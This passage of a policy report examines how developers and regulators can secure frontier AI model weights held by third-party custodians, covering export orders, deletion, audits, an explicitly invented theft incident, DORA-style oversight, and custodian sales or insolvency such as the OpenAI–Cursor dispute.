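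Two weeks later the department let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this exemption did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models the following week. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

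The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But Mayer Brown points out that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its source code or technology, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

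A custodian that receives such an order can't wait for a court to decide whether the order is valid. Its staff may also be in a weaker legal position than the model's users. Under US rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether merely using Fable falls under this rule, but doesn't extend that doubt to Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. The same reasoning would apply to a custodian's engineer who can read the weights. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, the order could also affect foreign staff who maintain AI infrastructure. A custodian using confidential computing could argue that its administrators never received the technology because they can't read the weights, but this argument is untested.

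The developer and custodian should agree on the following before any order arrives:

- who receives orders at night and at weekends, and how they tell the other company unless the law forbids it
- which administrators the custodian can lock out within an hour, and who will take over their work
- which guards, alarms, logs and key systems must keep running while the model is off
- who pays for idle machines, and that obeying a binding order does not breach the contract
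- that the custodian gives officials only what the order requires, and challenges an order that looks unlawful
- that a developer negotiating an exemption will ask for it to include the custodian's staff
- who must approve the restart.

The third item is easy to overlook because switching a model off does not remove its weights. The June order also required a licence to send the models abroad, so a developer whose only backup site is in another country should add a domestic one.

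### Why a certificate cannot prove deletion

When the contract ends, the custodian will probably offer a certificate of deletion. The 2014 edition of NIST's guidelines on erasing storage media, Special Publication 800-88, includes a sample form on which the person who erased a device records its serial number, the method used and how they checked the result. The form is useful evidence about the devices listed on it, but not about any device that the custodian forgot or deliberately left off.

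Inspections help only a little. If one of a custodian's 10,000 drives still holds the weights, an inspector who searches 500 at random has a 5 per cent chance of choosing that drive. Even a search of all 10,000 would miss a drive that an employee had taken home.

Destroying the decryption keys can be much more effective, because it makes every encrypted copy useless, including copies nobody knows about. It works only if all of these things are true:

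1. The weights arrived encrypted, and only approved software inside an enclave ever decrypted them.
2. Nobody at the custodian could copy the keys or the contents of the enclave's memory.
3. The developer has destroyed every copy of the keys, including its own backups and the keys to any retrained versions.

Suppose the custodian's engineers turned off the enclave to trace a fault, and the machine then crashed and saved its memory to a file on disk. That file would contain readable weights, and destroying the keys later would not make them unreadable. The NIST guidelines similarly warn against relying on key destruction if a device held sensitive data before someone turned on its encryption.

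If the custodian ever had a readable copy, the developer should assume that one may survive. The developer can still watch the custodian destroy the drives, require senior staff to sign statements that expose them to a lawsuit if false, and keep its right to inspect for several years. These steps make a hidden copy less likely and riskier to keep, but they don't give the developer the certainty it would have had if it had never sent the weights.

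Getting the weights back also matters when a custodian trains a model, because the custodian's machines may hold the only copy of the latest checkpoint. The developer should retrieve that checkpoint, check its digital fingerprint and run it before anyone deletes the custodian's copy.

### Continuous, quarterly and yearly checks

The developer should decide in advance which findings will make it suspend the custodian. Otherwise, an engineer who discovers something alarming will have to persuade an executive whose product depends on the custodian's service.

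| When | What the developer checks | Finding that triggers suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Logs, outbound data, attestation reports and requests for keys | An unexplained transfer of weights, a key request from an unlisted machine, or logs that stop for 15 minutes |
| Every quarter | The list of copies against storage records; the list of people with access against staff records; all subcustodians | A copy, a person or a company with access to the weights that nobody approved |
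| Every year | An unannounced attack using a dummy file; a rehearsal of suspension and deletion; owners, finances and insurance | The attackers remove the dummy file unnoticed, or the custodian cannot stop the model in the agreed time |

The contract should give the custodian a deadline to fix smaller problems, such as an expired insurance policy or a late training record. These do not put the weights in immediate danger, and a developer that suspends the service over them will soon come under pressure to stop checking.

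False alarms create the same pressure. If the continuous checks shut the service down every week, engineers will raise the thresholds until the alarms stop. A second approved site that is ready to take over makes a false alarm much less disruptive, though it adds another copy of the weights for the developer to protect. The developer should also record why each false alarm occurred and fix that cause before considering a higher threshold.

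### An invented incident

In this invented case, a cloud company holds encrypted weights, a contractor stores its backups, and the developer controls the keys. The developer can serve its customers from a second approved site.

| Date and time | What happens | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|
| March 9, 2027, 02:10 | An administrator's account at the contractor copies the encrypted file to an unlisted machine | The log alerts the contractor, the custodian and the developer together |
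| 02:25 | The developer's on-call engineer stops all key releases | The developer phones the custodian |
| 02:40 | The contractor closes the account and disconnects the machine, leaving it switched on to preserve evidence | The contractor tells the custodian, which tells the developer |
| 02:55 | The last approvals expire, the running machines erase their keys, and the second site takes over | The developer tells its customers about the interruption |
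| 08:00 | Senior staff review the evidence | The custodian warns other customers whose files the account could reach |
| March 10, 02:10 | The written report is due | The custodian sends it to the developer |
| March 14 | The EU code's five-day deadline expires | The developer reports to the AI Office, if it has signed the code |
| March 16 | Investigators find that the file left the contractor's network but that nobody obtained a key | The custodian and the developer update everyone they warned |
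| March 17 | The developer encrypts its remaining copies with a new key and destroys the old one | The developer confirms this to the custodian |
| March 30 | The contractor passes a new adversarial test, and a senior executive approves the restart | The developer tells the custodian to resume |

The on-call engineer suspends the service 15 minutes after the alarm, without knowing whether the transfer was innocent. If the engineer had waited for the investigators, the thief would have had a week to search the running machines for a key. The engineer should therefore be able to suspend the service alone, but restarting it should require someone more senior.

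The new key protects the developer's remaining copies, but the old key would still open the stolen one, so the developer has to destroy the old key. Even then, the thief can keep the file and hope that someone eventually finds a flaw in the encryption.

If the contractor had held readable weights, the thief would have had a working model as soon as the transfer finished. Even then, California and New York probably would not have required a report, because their rules cover a theft only if it causes an injury. The developer hears about it in minutes only because the contract requires more reporting than the law does.

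### Supervising through the developer or a list of eligible custodians

A regulator can check on custodians through the developer, admit only those that meet certain conditions, or oversee the largest ones itself.

Working through the developer is the simplest option, because one company is responsible for the weights wherever they are. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires the developer to protect them. But the regulator may learn only what the developer can. If the developer's contract lacks inspection rights, neither can inspect the custodian's data centre. A regulator could fix this by requiring developers to obtain inspection rights for themselves and the regulator.

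The US custody rule for investment advisers, rule 206(4)-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is an example of the second approach. A registered adviser with custody of clients' money or securities must generally keep them with a "qualified custodian", such as an insured bank or a registered broker. In many cases an independent accountant must also verify the assets once a year, without advance notice to the adviser. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day.

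The rule legally binds investment advisers, but it is only an analogy for AI. A similar rule for weights could allow developers to send an SL3 model only to companies that had passed an SL3 test. This would spare each developer from repeating the same basic checks and help small developers that cannot afford them.

But the accountant's method does not work well for model weights. A count reveals stolen shares because they are missing from the client's account, but copying a model leaves every authorised copy in place. An inspector would have to search for extra copies and test whether data can get out, which takes far longer than a count. A custodian's eligibility can also become outdated, because a data centre's security can change overnight, whereas a bank's legal status rarely changes. A regulator that used this approach would need to be able to suspend custodians quickly, and developers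 would still have to compare the eligible ones.

### Direct oversight under DORA

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, sets rules for contracts and provides for direct oversight of important suppliers. It is in force and applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms, and to the technology companies that serve them.

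Article 30 of DORA, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*, requires each supplier contract to set out both sides' rights and duties in a single written document, describe the services, and indicate whether the supplier may subcontract critical work. ITLawCo's *Article 30 of DORA* explains that the contract must also identify where the supplier stores and processes data. Other required terms cover the security and return of data, help during incidents, cooperation with regulators, and the right to end the contract.

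Bastion's *DORA Contractual Requirements* lists extra terms for contracts that cover critical or important functions. The customer and the financial regulator must both have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must have emergency plans and test them, take part in realistic attack tests, and keep providing the service during a transition period when the customer leaves. A developer could copy most of these terms, but it would have to add its own on permitted uses, keys and deletion.

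EU regulators can designate a technology supplier as "critical", which brings it under their direct oversight. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists four criteria: how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its financial customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The regulators collect the evidence from registers of contracts that financial firms must keep, and let the supplier respond before they decide, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

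One of three EU financial authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. Joint examination teams from the EU and national authorities support the lead overseer, according to EBA's *DORA oversight*. The overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months.

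The recommendations are weaker. A supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. National regulators can then, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the supplier. How serious this threat is depends on how many bank customers the supplier has, and it is almost meaningless if there are none.

The authorities made the first 19 designations on November 18, 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as the data-centre companies Equinix and InterXion. By May 2026 the authorities had set up examination teams and drafted their oversight plans for the year, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

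### Which approach could reach a cloud company today

| Approach | Reach over a cloud company that holds weights | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer | Indirect, through the developer's legal duties and its contract | The regulator may see no more than the developer can |
| Eligible custodians | None, because the US rule covers only advisers' client assets | Lawmakers would have to create a new scheme |
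| Direct oversight under DORA | Direct for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | It protects financial services and covers weights only incidentally |

DORA comes closest to direct supervision of companies that hold weights, but its reach is narrower than the list suggests. ESMA says DORA aims to protect the financial sector's resilience. If a European bank uses a model on Amazon's cloud, an overseer could reasonably ask how Amazon secures the service. It would have much less reason to examine the unfinished models that Anthropic trains at Project Rainier. Those machines are also in the United States, where EU overseers can inspect a site only if it serves EU financial firms, the supplier consents, and the American authorities do not object.

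The designation test would also miss some important custodians. A specialist cloud company could hold the weights of four frontier models and still not be designated, because few banks use it. A similar law for AI should instead base designation on how many models a company holds, how dangerous they are, and how much harm a theft would do.

For now, regulators should work through developers and insist on contracts that give regulators access to the custodian, as DORA does in finance. This approach could start soonest because the developer's duties already exist. For models that need SL4 or SL5 protection, lawmakers should add an eligibility test for custodians and direct inspections, because a developer eager to launch is a poor judge of whether its supplier can stop a foreign intelligence service.

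### What RAND found in other industries

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at how other American industries make companies follow security rules. They say they reviewed seven sets of rules but list eight, which cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, contractors with classified information, other defence contractors, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom were current employees of AI developers.

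They found four elements that a set of rules needs in order to work:

- **Leadership and capacity.** The body in charge needs legal authority, money and experts. The number of staff investigating breaches of health records fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose substantially.
- **Security requirements.** Companies need to know what to achieve. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, and flexible ones suit companies with different buildings and equipment.
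- **Verification.** Someone independent has to check. The Department of Defense once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but when auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found missing basics such as multifactor authentication.
- **Enforcement.** Companies must have something to lose, such as money, a licence, a government contract or their reputation.

Approval schemes can also fail because they are too slow. Delays in FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme, led some agencies to use services it had not authorised. A list of eligible custodians could have the same problem. If approval took 18 months, developers would press for exemptions or use unapproved companies wherever the law allowed.

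Mitch and colleagues set out four possible systems for AI without recommending a single one, and say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think the models are. All four are proposals, and they concern developers, not custodians.

| Option | Who would have to take part | RAND's view of the security achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by a government agency | All developers of high-risk models | High |
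| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Volunteers, who must then follow its rules | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low |

The ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues say there was too little public data to determine which existing rules produce the best security. They expect the government option to put the greatest burden on industry.

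That option, the most detailed, would require developers of the largest models to submit security plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours, send quarterly risk reports, and let government teams try to break in. Fines for critical violations could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. The developer in the earlier example saved $30 million a year by choosing custodian A over B, and such a fine would exceed that saving within five days. But the study also suggests capping fines at a share of revenue, such as 2 per cent. At that rate, only a developer with revenue above $1.5 billion could be fined more than $30 million.

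The proposed repair deadlines are less convincing. A developer would have 30 days to fix a critical security failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one. Thirty days may be reasonable for rebuilding a storage system, but the regulator should not let the weights stay on a system with an open route to the internet during that time. The study allows suspensions for repeated or severe violations. A rule for custodians should make suspension automatic when the weights are exposed.

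The authorisation option also fails to protect the copy of the weights that the developer keeps. Some models already reach federal agencies through approved cloud services, even though their developers do not apply the full set of controls to their own development systems.

### How much a regulator should collect

A regulator needs enough detail to tell whether a custodian is secure or only looks secure in its reports. Experience with defence contractors suggests that the regulator cannot rely on the custodian's word. But a file listing every copy of a model, the people who can access it and any unfixed flaws would be almost as useful to a thief as to the regulator.

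A regulator that collected security plans and vulnerability assessments from every custodian would create a single target that could help a thief reach several developers' models. In January 2024, an intruder broke into a system used in one of the programmes RAND studied, through which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, collected information from high-risk chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, but warned that the intruder might have seen the plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments.

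Mitch and colleagues suggest a secure portal for registering models and an annual public report that does not identify developers. Removing names may not keep developers anonymous, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. If the report mentioned that one developer had moved its largest model to a new site in Texas, most readers could guess which developer it was.

The regulator should be able to see everything but remove very little information from the custodian's site. Its inspectors could read the logs, floor plans and test results there, choose which systems to examine, and record only their conclusions. For example, a quarterly report could state that the custodian had one critical flaw for 12 days and has now fixed it, without describing the flaw or the machine affected. If the flaw hasn't been fixed, an inspector should learn the details in person.

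Under this approach, inspectors have to travel, and a regulator without its own copies will find it harder to compare custodians or to prove a violation later. The custodian could keep sealed copies of the evidence while the regulator holds only their digital fingerprints. The inspectors could then detect any later change, and the regulator could demand the originals if it brought a case.

During an incident, officials can't wait for a visit to find out which model is at risk, which site holds it and whom to call. A few named officials should keep a short list of these details on a system with no connection to the internet.

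## When the custodian or the developer gets a new owner

A developer checks who owns a custodian before handing over the weights, but a sale can replace those owners in a day. The new owner might compete with the developer, answer to a foreign government or want to spend less on guards. The developer can be sold too, and the custodian then has to work out whose instructions to follow. Lawyers call it a change of control when someone new gains the power to direct a company.

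### What a sale or insolvency changes by default

The effects depend on what the buyer bought. The table shows the usual position in the United States if the contract doesn't cover a change of owner.

| Event | Custody contract | Keys | Staff access | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone buys the custodian's shares | Continues automatically | Stay where they are, but the new owner can give orders to the custodian's key holders | Continues automatically | Stay with the same companies |
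| Someone buys the custodian's business or machines | Passes only if the seller transfers it, which may need the developer's consent | Keys stored on the machines go with them; keys the developer holds do not | Accounts work until someone closes them | The seller answers for its past failures; the buyer mostly takes on only what it agrees to |
| Someone buys the developer or the weights | Continues after a share sale; needs a transfer if the buyer takes only the weights | Stay with the developer after a share sale; otherwise the seller must hand them over, and may keep copies | The seller's engineers keep their access until someone removes it | Stay with the developer after a share sale; may fall on nobody if only the weights change hands |
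| The custodian or the developer becomes insolvent | A court can let the company keep it, transfer it or drop it | No automatic change | Continues, even for staff about to lose their jobs | Continue, though the money to meet them may run out |

A share sale is the easiest change of ownership to overlook because the custodian remains the same legal entity. A clause that forbids the custodian to transfer the contract usually doesn't cover a share sale, since the contract stays with the custodian. The developer needs a separate change-of-control clause that lets it act when the custodian's owners change.

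A change-of-control clause should cover more than the purchase of a majority stake. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Nvidia has sizeable stakes in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, and in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. A developer could ask for notice when anyone acquires 10 per cent of a custodian or a seat on its board, and for the right to leave when a rival reaches 25 per cent or anyone gains the power to choose most of the directors. The clause should also cover a lender that takes over the machines after a missed payment.

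In an asset sale, the buyer may buy only one of the custodian's data centres. If the weights are still on the drives when the building changes hands, the buyer has them, whether or not the developer agreed to transfer the contract. The custodian should therefore have to remove the weights before it hands over the equipment, unless the developer has approved the buyer. In the EU and the UK, employees usually move to the buyer with the business, so the same administrators could keep their passwords while working for a company the developer has never checked.

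When the developer or the weights change hands, an impostor could pose as the new owner and ask the custodian for a copy. The custodian should accept instructions from the new owner only after the seller and the buyer have both signed a notice naming the people who can now give them. It should then confirm the notice by phoning someone at the developer it knew before the sale.

### Insolvency

Many contracts let one side leave if the other goes bankrupt, but US bankruptcy law generally makes such a clause unenforceable if the bankruptcy is the only reason for leaving. The court can also let a bankrupt custodian transfer the contract to a buyer, sometimes even if the contract forbids transfers. An exception applies where other law would let the developer refuse a substitute custodian, as with many patent and copyright licences. A developer could argue that permission to hold its weights is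 such a licence, but the argument is untested.

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops other companies from seizing the bankrupt company's property or ending its contracts without the court's permission. If the custodian goes bankrupt, the developer may have to ask a judge before collecting its weights, because the custodian owns the drives they are stored on. The contract should state that the custodian never owns the weights, cannot offer them to a lender as security, and cannot keep them over an unpaid bill.

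The developer should also tie its right to withhold keys to security failures. For example, the contract could require two guards at every entrance and let the developer withhold keys whenever there are fewer. This condition also applies to a solvent custodian, so it is more likely to survive in court than a clause that mentions bankruptcy. The developer should still ask the court for urgent permission, because a judge might see withholding the keys as an attempt to escape the contract.

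If the developer goes bankrupt, creditors can sell its weights and will usually want the highest price. Bankruptcy law also lets companies with licences to certain intellectual property, including trade secrets, keep using it after the bankrupt owner drops the contract. A customer with a readable copy might then be able to keep running the model with no developer left to supervise it.

The closest precedent for selling something this sensitive is the sale of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. The drug maker Regeneron initially won the auction with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, later offered $305 million and promised to honour the company's privacy policies, including customers' right to delete their data. More than two dozen states sued over the sale, but a judge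 approved the non-profit's purchase that June.

The court had also appointed a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. The bankruptcy code provides for this when a company sells consumers' personal information in breach of its privacy policy, but model weights are not personal information. In a sale of frontier weights, nobody in court would be specifically responsible for assessing whether the highest bidder could protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service. Lawmakers could require a security ombudsman or make the sale depend on a regulator's consent.

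### New York's RAISE Act after a sale

As first passed, New York's RAISE Act would have moved its duties to some buyers. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that the buyer would have become the "large developer" if the seller transferred full intellectual property rights in the model and kept none for itself. A seller could therefore have stopped the duties from passing to the buyer by keeping a minor right, such as permission to use the model in its own research.

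The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the transfer clause. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, regardless of who owns the model now.

If someone buys the developer's shares, little changes, because the same company still has the duties. It may gain more duties, since its affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold for the stricter rules. A developer with $100 million in revenue would cross that threshold if a company with $10 billion in revenue bought it.

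But if a company that has never trained a frontier model buys only the weights, it appears to have no duties under the act. It could run the model without publishing a safety framework or reporting a theft that led to a death. The seller remains a frontier developer because it trained the model, but its framework has to cover only its own frontier models, and it could argue that the model it sold is no longer one of them.

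A buyer that retrains the weights might become a frontier developer, because the act's definition of a frontier model adds the computing used for retraining to the original total. However, the buyer could argue that the definition of a developer counts only the computing it used itself or intends to use. If a court agreed, a buyer could remove the model's safeguards with a small amount of retraining and still fall outside the act.

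California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer in much the same way. The EU's approach is better here because a buyer that put the model on the European market under its own name would probably become its provider and take on the cybersecurity duty in Article 55.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), which also takes effect in January, requires a large frontier developer to file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model transfers or the reported information materially changes.

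A privately held developer has to file a statement listing everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 per cent. A rival could therefore buy 49 per cent of a publicly traded developer without appearing in the statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily ignore.

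The section doesn't require developers to name their custodians or the custodians' owners. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could probably ask for the name of every company that holds a readable copy. The sale of a custodian might then count as a material change and require a new filing. Asking for the names would be easier than passing another law, though the office would have to keep the answers secret.

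### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, offers models from several developers. In February 2026 SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In June SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, and the purchase closed on August 14.

On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX, so OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would follow the terms.

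OpenAI's contract gave it "a limited time window" to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI did not say how long the window was, but it said it was giving the maximum notice, and November 12 was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the limit may have been 90 days. Cursor's users had 76 days from the announcement to prepare. In the meantime, OpenAI refused to give Cursor any new models, including Astra.

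Musk replied "I couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the companies were talking. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) quotes him as saying Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic.

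OpenAI competes with SpaceX in AI, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much its decision had to do with the terms of service. Anthropic, another competitor, said within hours that it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

The shutoff never happened. On November 12 OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to the French news report *OpenAI fait volte-face* from Clubic. On December 2 the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra.

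OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs, but did not describe them. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether SpaceX accepted strict new controls or the companies simply agreed on a price.

This dispute was about access to OpenAI's models, not custody of their weights. OpenAI could have ended the service by refusing Cursor's requests, and nothing in the reports suggests that Cursor ever held a copy of the weights. If Cursor had held a readable copy, SpaceX would have controlled it from August 14, about three months before the proposed shutoff. A limit on outbound data would hardly have helped, because SpaceX would have owned the machines and had no need to move the weights off them.

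A custody contract should therefore let the developer act once an agreement to sell is signed, before the sale closes. OpenAI's right to cancel arose only after the change of control, although SpaceX had announced the deal in June. Acting on rumours would be too early. In 2025, according to Channel Insider, Anthropic sharply reduced the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. That purchase later fell through.

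The trust between OpenAI and SpaceX would matter much more if SpaceX became a custodian. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's speculation that SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent space in its data centres, as Anthropic already does, but this is unconfirmed.

Another of SpaceX's data-centre contracts has a simpler exit term. The AI start-up Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power through 2029. According to OODA Loop's *SpaceX signs computing power deal with open source AI startup Reflection*, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months. A developer with this term could leave a custodian whose new owner it distrusted without having to prove anything. But the new owner could also end the contract on 90 days' notice, perhaps in the middle of a training run, so the developer should ask for a longer notice period when the custodian ends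 the contract.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores model weights, so its sale is closer to a custodian getting a new owner than a developer getting one. Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* on September 3 that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the platform, which hosts more than 3 million models.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting different clouds and chips, and not require users to run their models on Nvidia's hardware. The Indian Express notes that rival chip makers may still be less willing to rely on a platform that Nvidia owns.

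Hugging Face's current owners remain in charge until its sale to Nvidia closes, which Nvidia expects in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

None of Huang's promises concern private or gated weights. A promise of openness is wrong for these files, because their owners need to know that Nvidia's own model and chip teams won't be able to read them. The lack of such an assurance could affect some of Nvidia's competitors, since *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*, a UA.News article relaying a CNBC report, says that Hugging Face also sells tools to organisations working with closed AI systems, including chip makers.

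If Nvidia buys Hugging Face's shares, Hugging Face's existing agreements will generally continue, with whatever protection they give to private files. Before the sale closes, a developer should check whether its agreement limits access by a parent company, lets Hugging Face change the terms, and states how long deleted files remain in backups. If the agreement doesn't address access by a parent company, the developer should get a written promise or move its private weights elsewhere.

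Moving gated weights to another platform gives less protection, because approved users may already have downloaded them, but it would still stop the new owner from controlling the approval list or seeing who asks for access.

The purchase could also weaken Trask and colleagues' argument that breaking an enclave would take collusion between a cloud company and a chip maker. Nvidia would fill both roles if it supplied the graphics chips, signed their attestation reports and ran the service that hosted the weights. There is no evidence that Nvidia would abuse this position, but a developer could no longer rely on two companies to check each other.

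### Rules for reactors, classified work and trusts

OpenAI had to rely on its contract because no regulator had to approve Cursor's new owner on security grounds. By contrast, section 184 of the US Atomic Energy Act prohibits anyone from transferring a reactor licence, directly or through a change of control, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. The buyer must show that it has the technical skill and money to run the plant. The rule also covers involuntary transfers, so a bankruptcy court cannot give the licence to the highest bidder without that consent.

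This law applies to AI only by analogy, but it is the best example to follow for custodians with readable copies of weights that need SL4 or SL5 protection. A regulator would examine the buyer before it gained control, when refusing the deal is still useful. The main drawback is delay, because a failing custodian might run out of money for guards while officials review the only company willing to rescue it. Lawmakers should therefore let the regulator appoint a temporary caretaker, or order the custodian to move the weights to a site that has already passed inspection.

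Companies cleared to handle US classified information must notify the government even earlier, when they begin negotiations that could reasonably be expected to lead to a foreign takeover. They must also explain how they would limit the new owner's influence. One method is a proxy agreement, under which government-approved US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares. The owner keeps most of the financial benefits but gives up most of its control. A company that cannot agree on suitable limits can lose its clearance.

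A developer could ask for a similar separation when a rival buys its custodian. The rival would receive the profits, but independent directors would run the subsidiary that holds the weights and choose its administrators. This would be more convincing than a promise by the rival's managers not to look at the weights. The separation would also have to apply to domestic buyers, which the rules on foreign control do not cover (SpaceX and Cursor, for example, are both American).

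A developer probably cannot expect to hear about secret negotiations to sell its custodian. A listed custodian may be unable to warn one customer before it tells its shareholders, and the news could leak. The custodian could more realistically tell the developer within a day of signing an agreement. A regulator that can keep the information confidential could ask for earlier notice.

Trust law has useful rules for what happens after control passes. Under section 812 of the Uniform Trust Code, a new trustee must take reasonable steps to make the former trustee hand over the trust's property and to remedy any breach of trust it knows the former trustee committed. Under section 707, the departing trustee generally remains responsible for protecting the property until the handover.

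A new custodian of weights would have to search for every copy its predecessor made and report any missing from the records. The old custodian would have to keep guarding its copies until the developer confirmed that the handover was complete. Unlike a former trustee, it might still have a copy afterwards, so its duty not to use or disclose the weights should have no end date.

A new trustee is not usually liable for a predecessor's breach unless it lets the breach continue or fails to seek a remedy. The same rule makes sense for model weights. If a buyer finds an unlisted backup in its second week and reports it immediately, punishing the buyer would discourage later buyers from reporting what they find.

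### From the announcement to 90 days after closing

The following schedule adapts these rules to the sale of a custodian. The deadlines are suggestions, and the developer should put its own in the contract.

| When | What to do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day of a signed agreement | Give notice of the buyer's name, owners, lenders and expected closing date | Custodian |
| Within two days | Freeze new copies, models, subcustodians and administrators unless the developer approves them in writing | Custodian; the developer checks the logs |
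| Within two weeks | List every copy, key, account and subcustodian, then compare the list with the storage records | Both |
| Within 30 days of full information about the buyer | Complete fresh due diligence and choose consent, consent with conditions, or exit | Developer |
| Before closing | Remove any readable copy that the buyer does not have permission to hold | Custodian, with the developer's inspectors |
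| Closing day | Encrypt the remaining weights with new keys and refuse all access to the buyer's staff until the developer approves them | Developer |
| Within seven days of closing | Close the accounts of anyone who has left or changed jobs, and replace shared passwords | Custodian; the developer tests the old accounts |
| Within 30 days of closing | Attack the system with a dummy file to see whether security has declined | Developer's testers |
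| Within 60 days of closing, if leaving | Move the service to another approved site and test it | Both |
| Within 90 days of closing, if leaving | Destroy the old keys, delete all copies and sign statements about them | Custodian; the developer destroys its keys |

If a custodian that is being sold holds only encrypted weights and the developer controls the keys, most of the work of moving the weights elsewhere can safely happen after the sale closes. An unencrypted copy needs to be removed before then, because new keys cannot protect a file the buyer can already open. If the developer cannot vet the buyer in time, it should treat the buyer as unacceptable.

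The freeze should also apply to the sale itself. Potential buyers usually want to inspect a company's buildings, contracts and computer systems before making an offer. A rival that never intended to buy could learn a lot about how a custodian protects its customers' weights. The custodian should keep these details out of the documents it shows to bidders, and should not let any bidder into a room where it could reach the machines.

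A developer that waits until the sale closes to start preparing a replacement site may not be able to leave in time. Suppose the site takes 120 days to prepare and the sale closes 60 days after the announcement. A developer that starts at the announcement will be ready 60 days after closing. If it waits until closing, it will miss the 90-day deadline by 30 days.

A custodian may become insolvent or be seized without warning. The developer should first stop new copies and secure the keys, and leave the paperwork for later. It should also make sure someone is still paying the guards.

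When the developer or its weights are sold, the custodian should allow no new copies of the weights until it has confirmed who can give instructions. The buyer should appoint its own key administrators and remove the seller's. If the buyer bought only the weights, the seller must also delete its own copies, including any on researchers' laptops, or it will still be able to run the model.

### Automatic termination or continued service

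Some developers may prefer a contract that ends automatically when the custodian gets a new owner. Nobody would then have to assess the buyer under pressure, and a hostile buyer would gain nothing by delaying the discussion.

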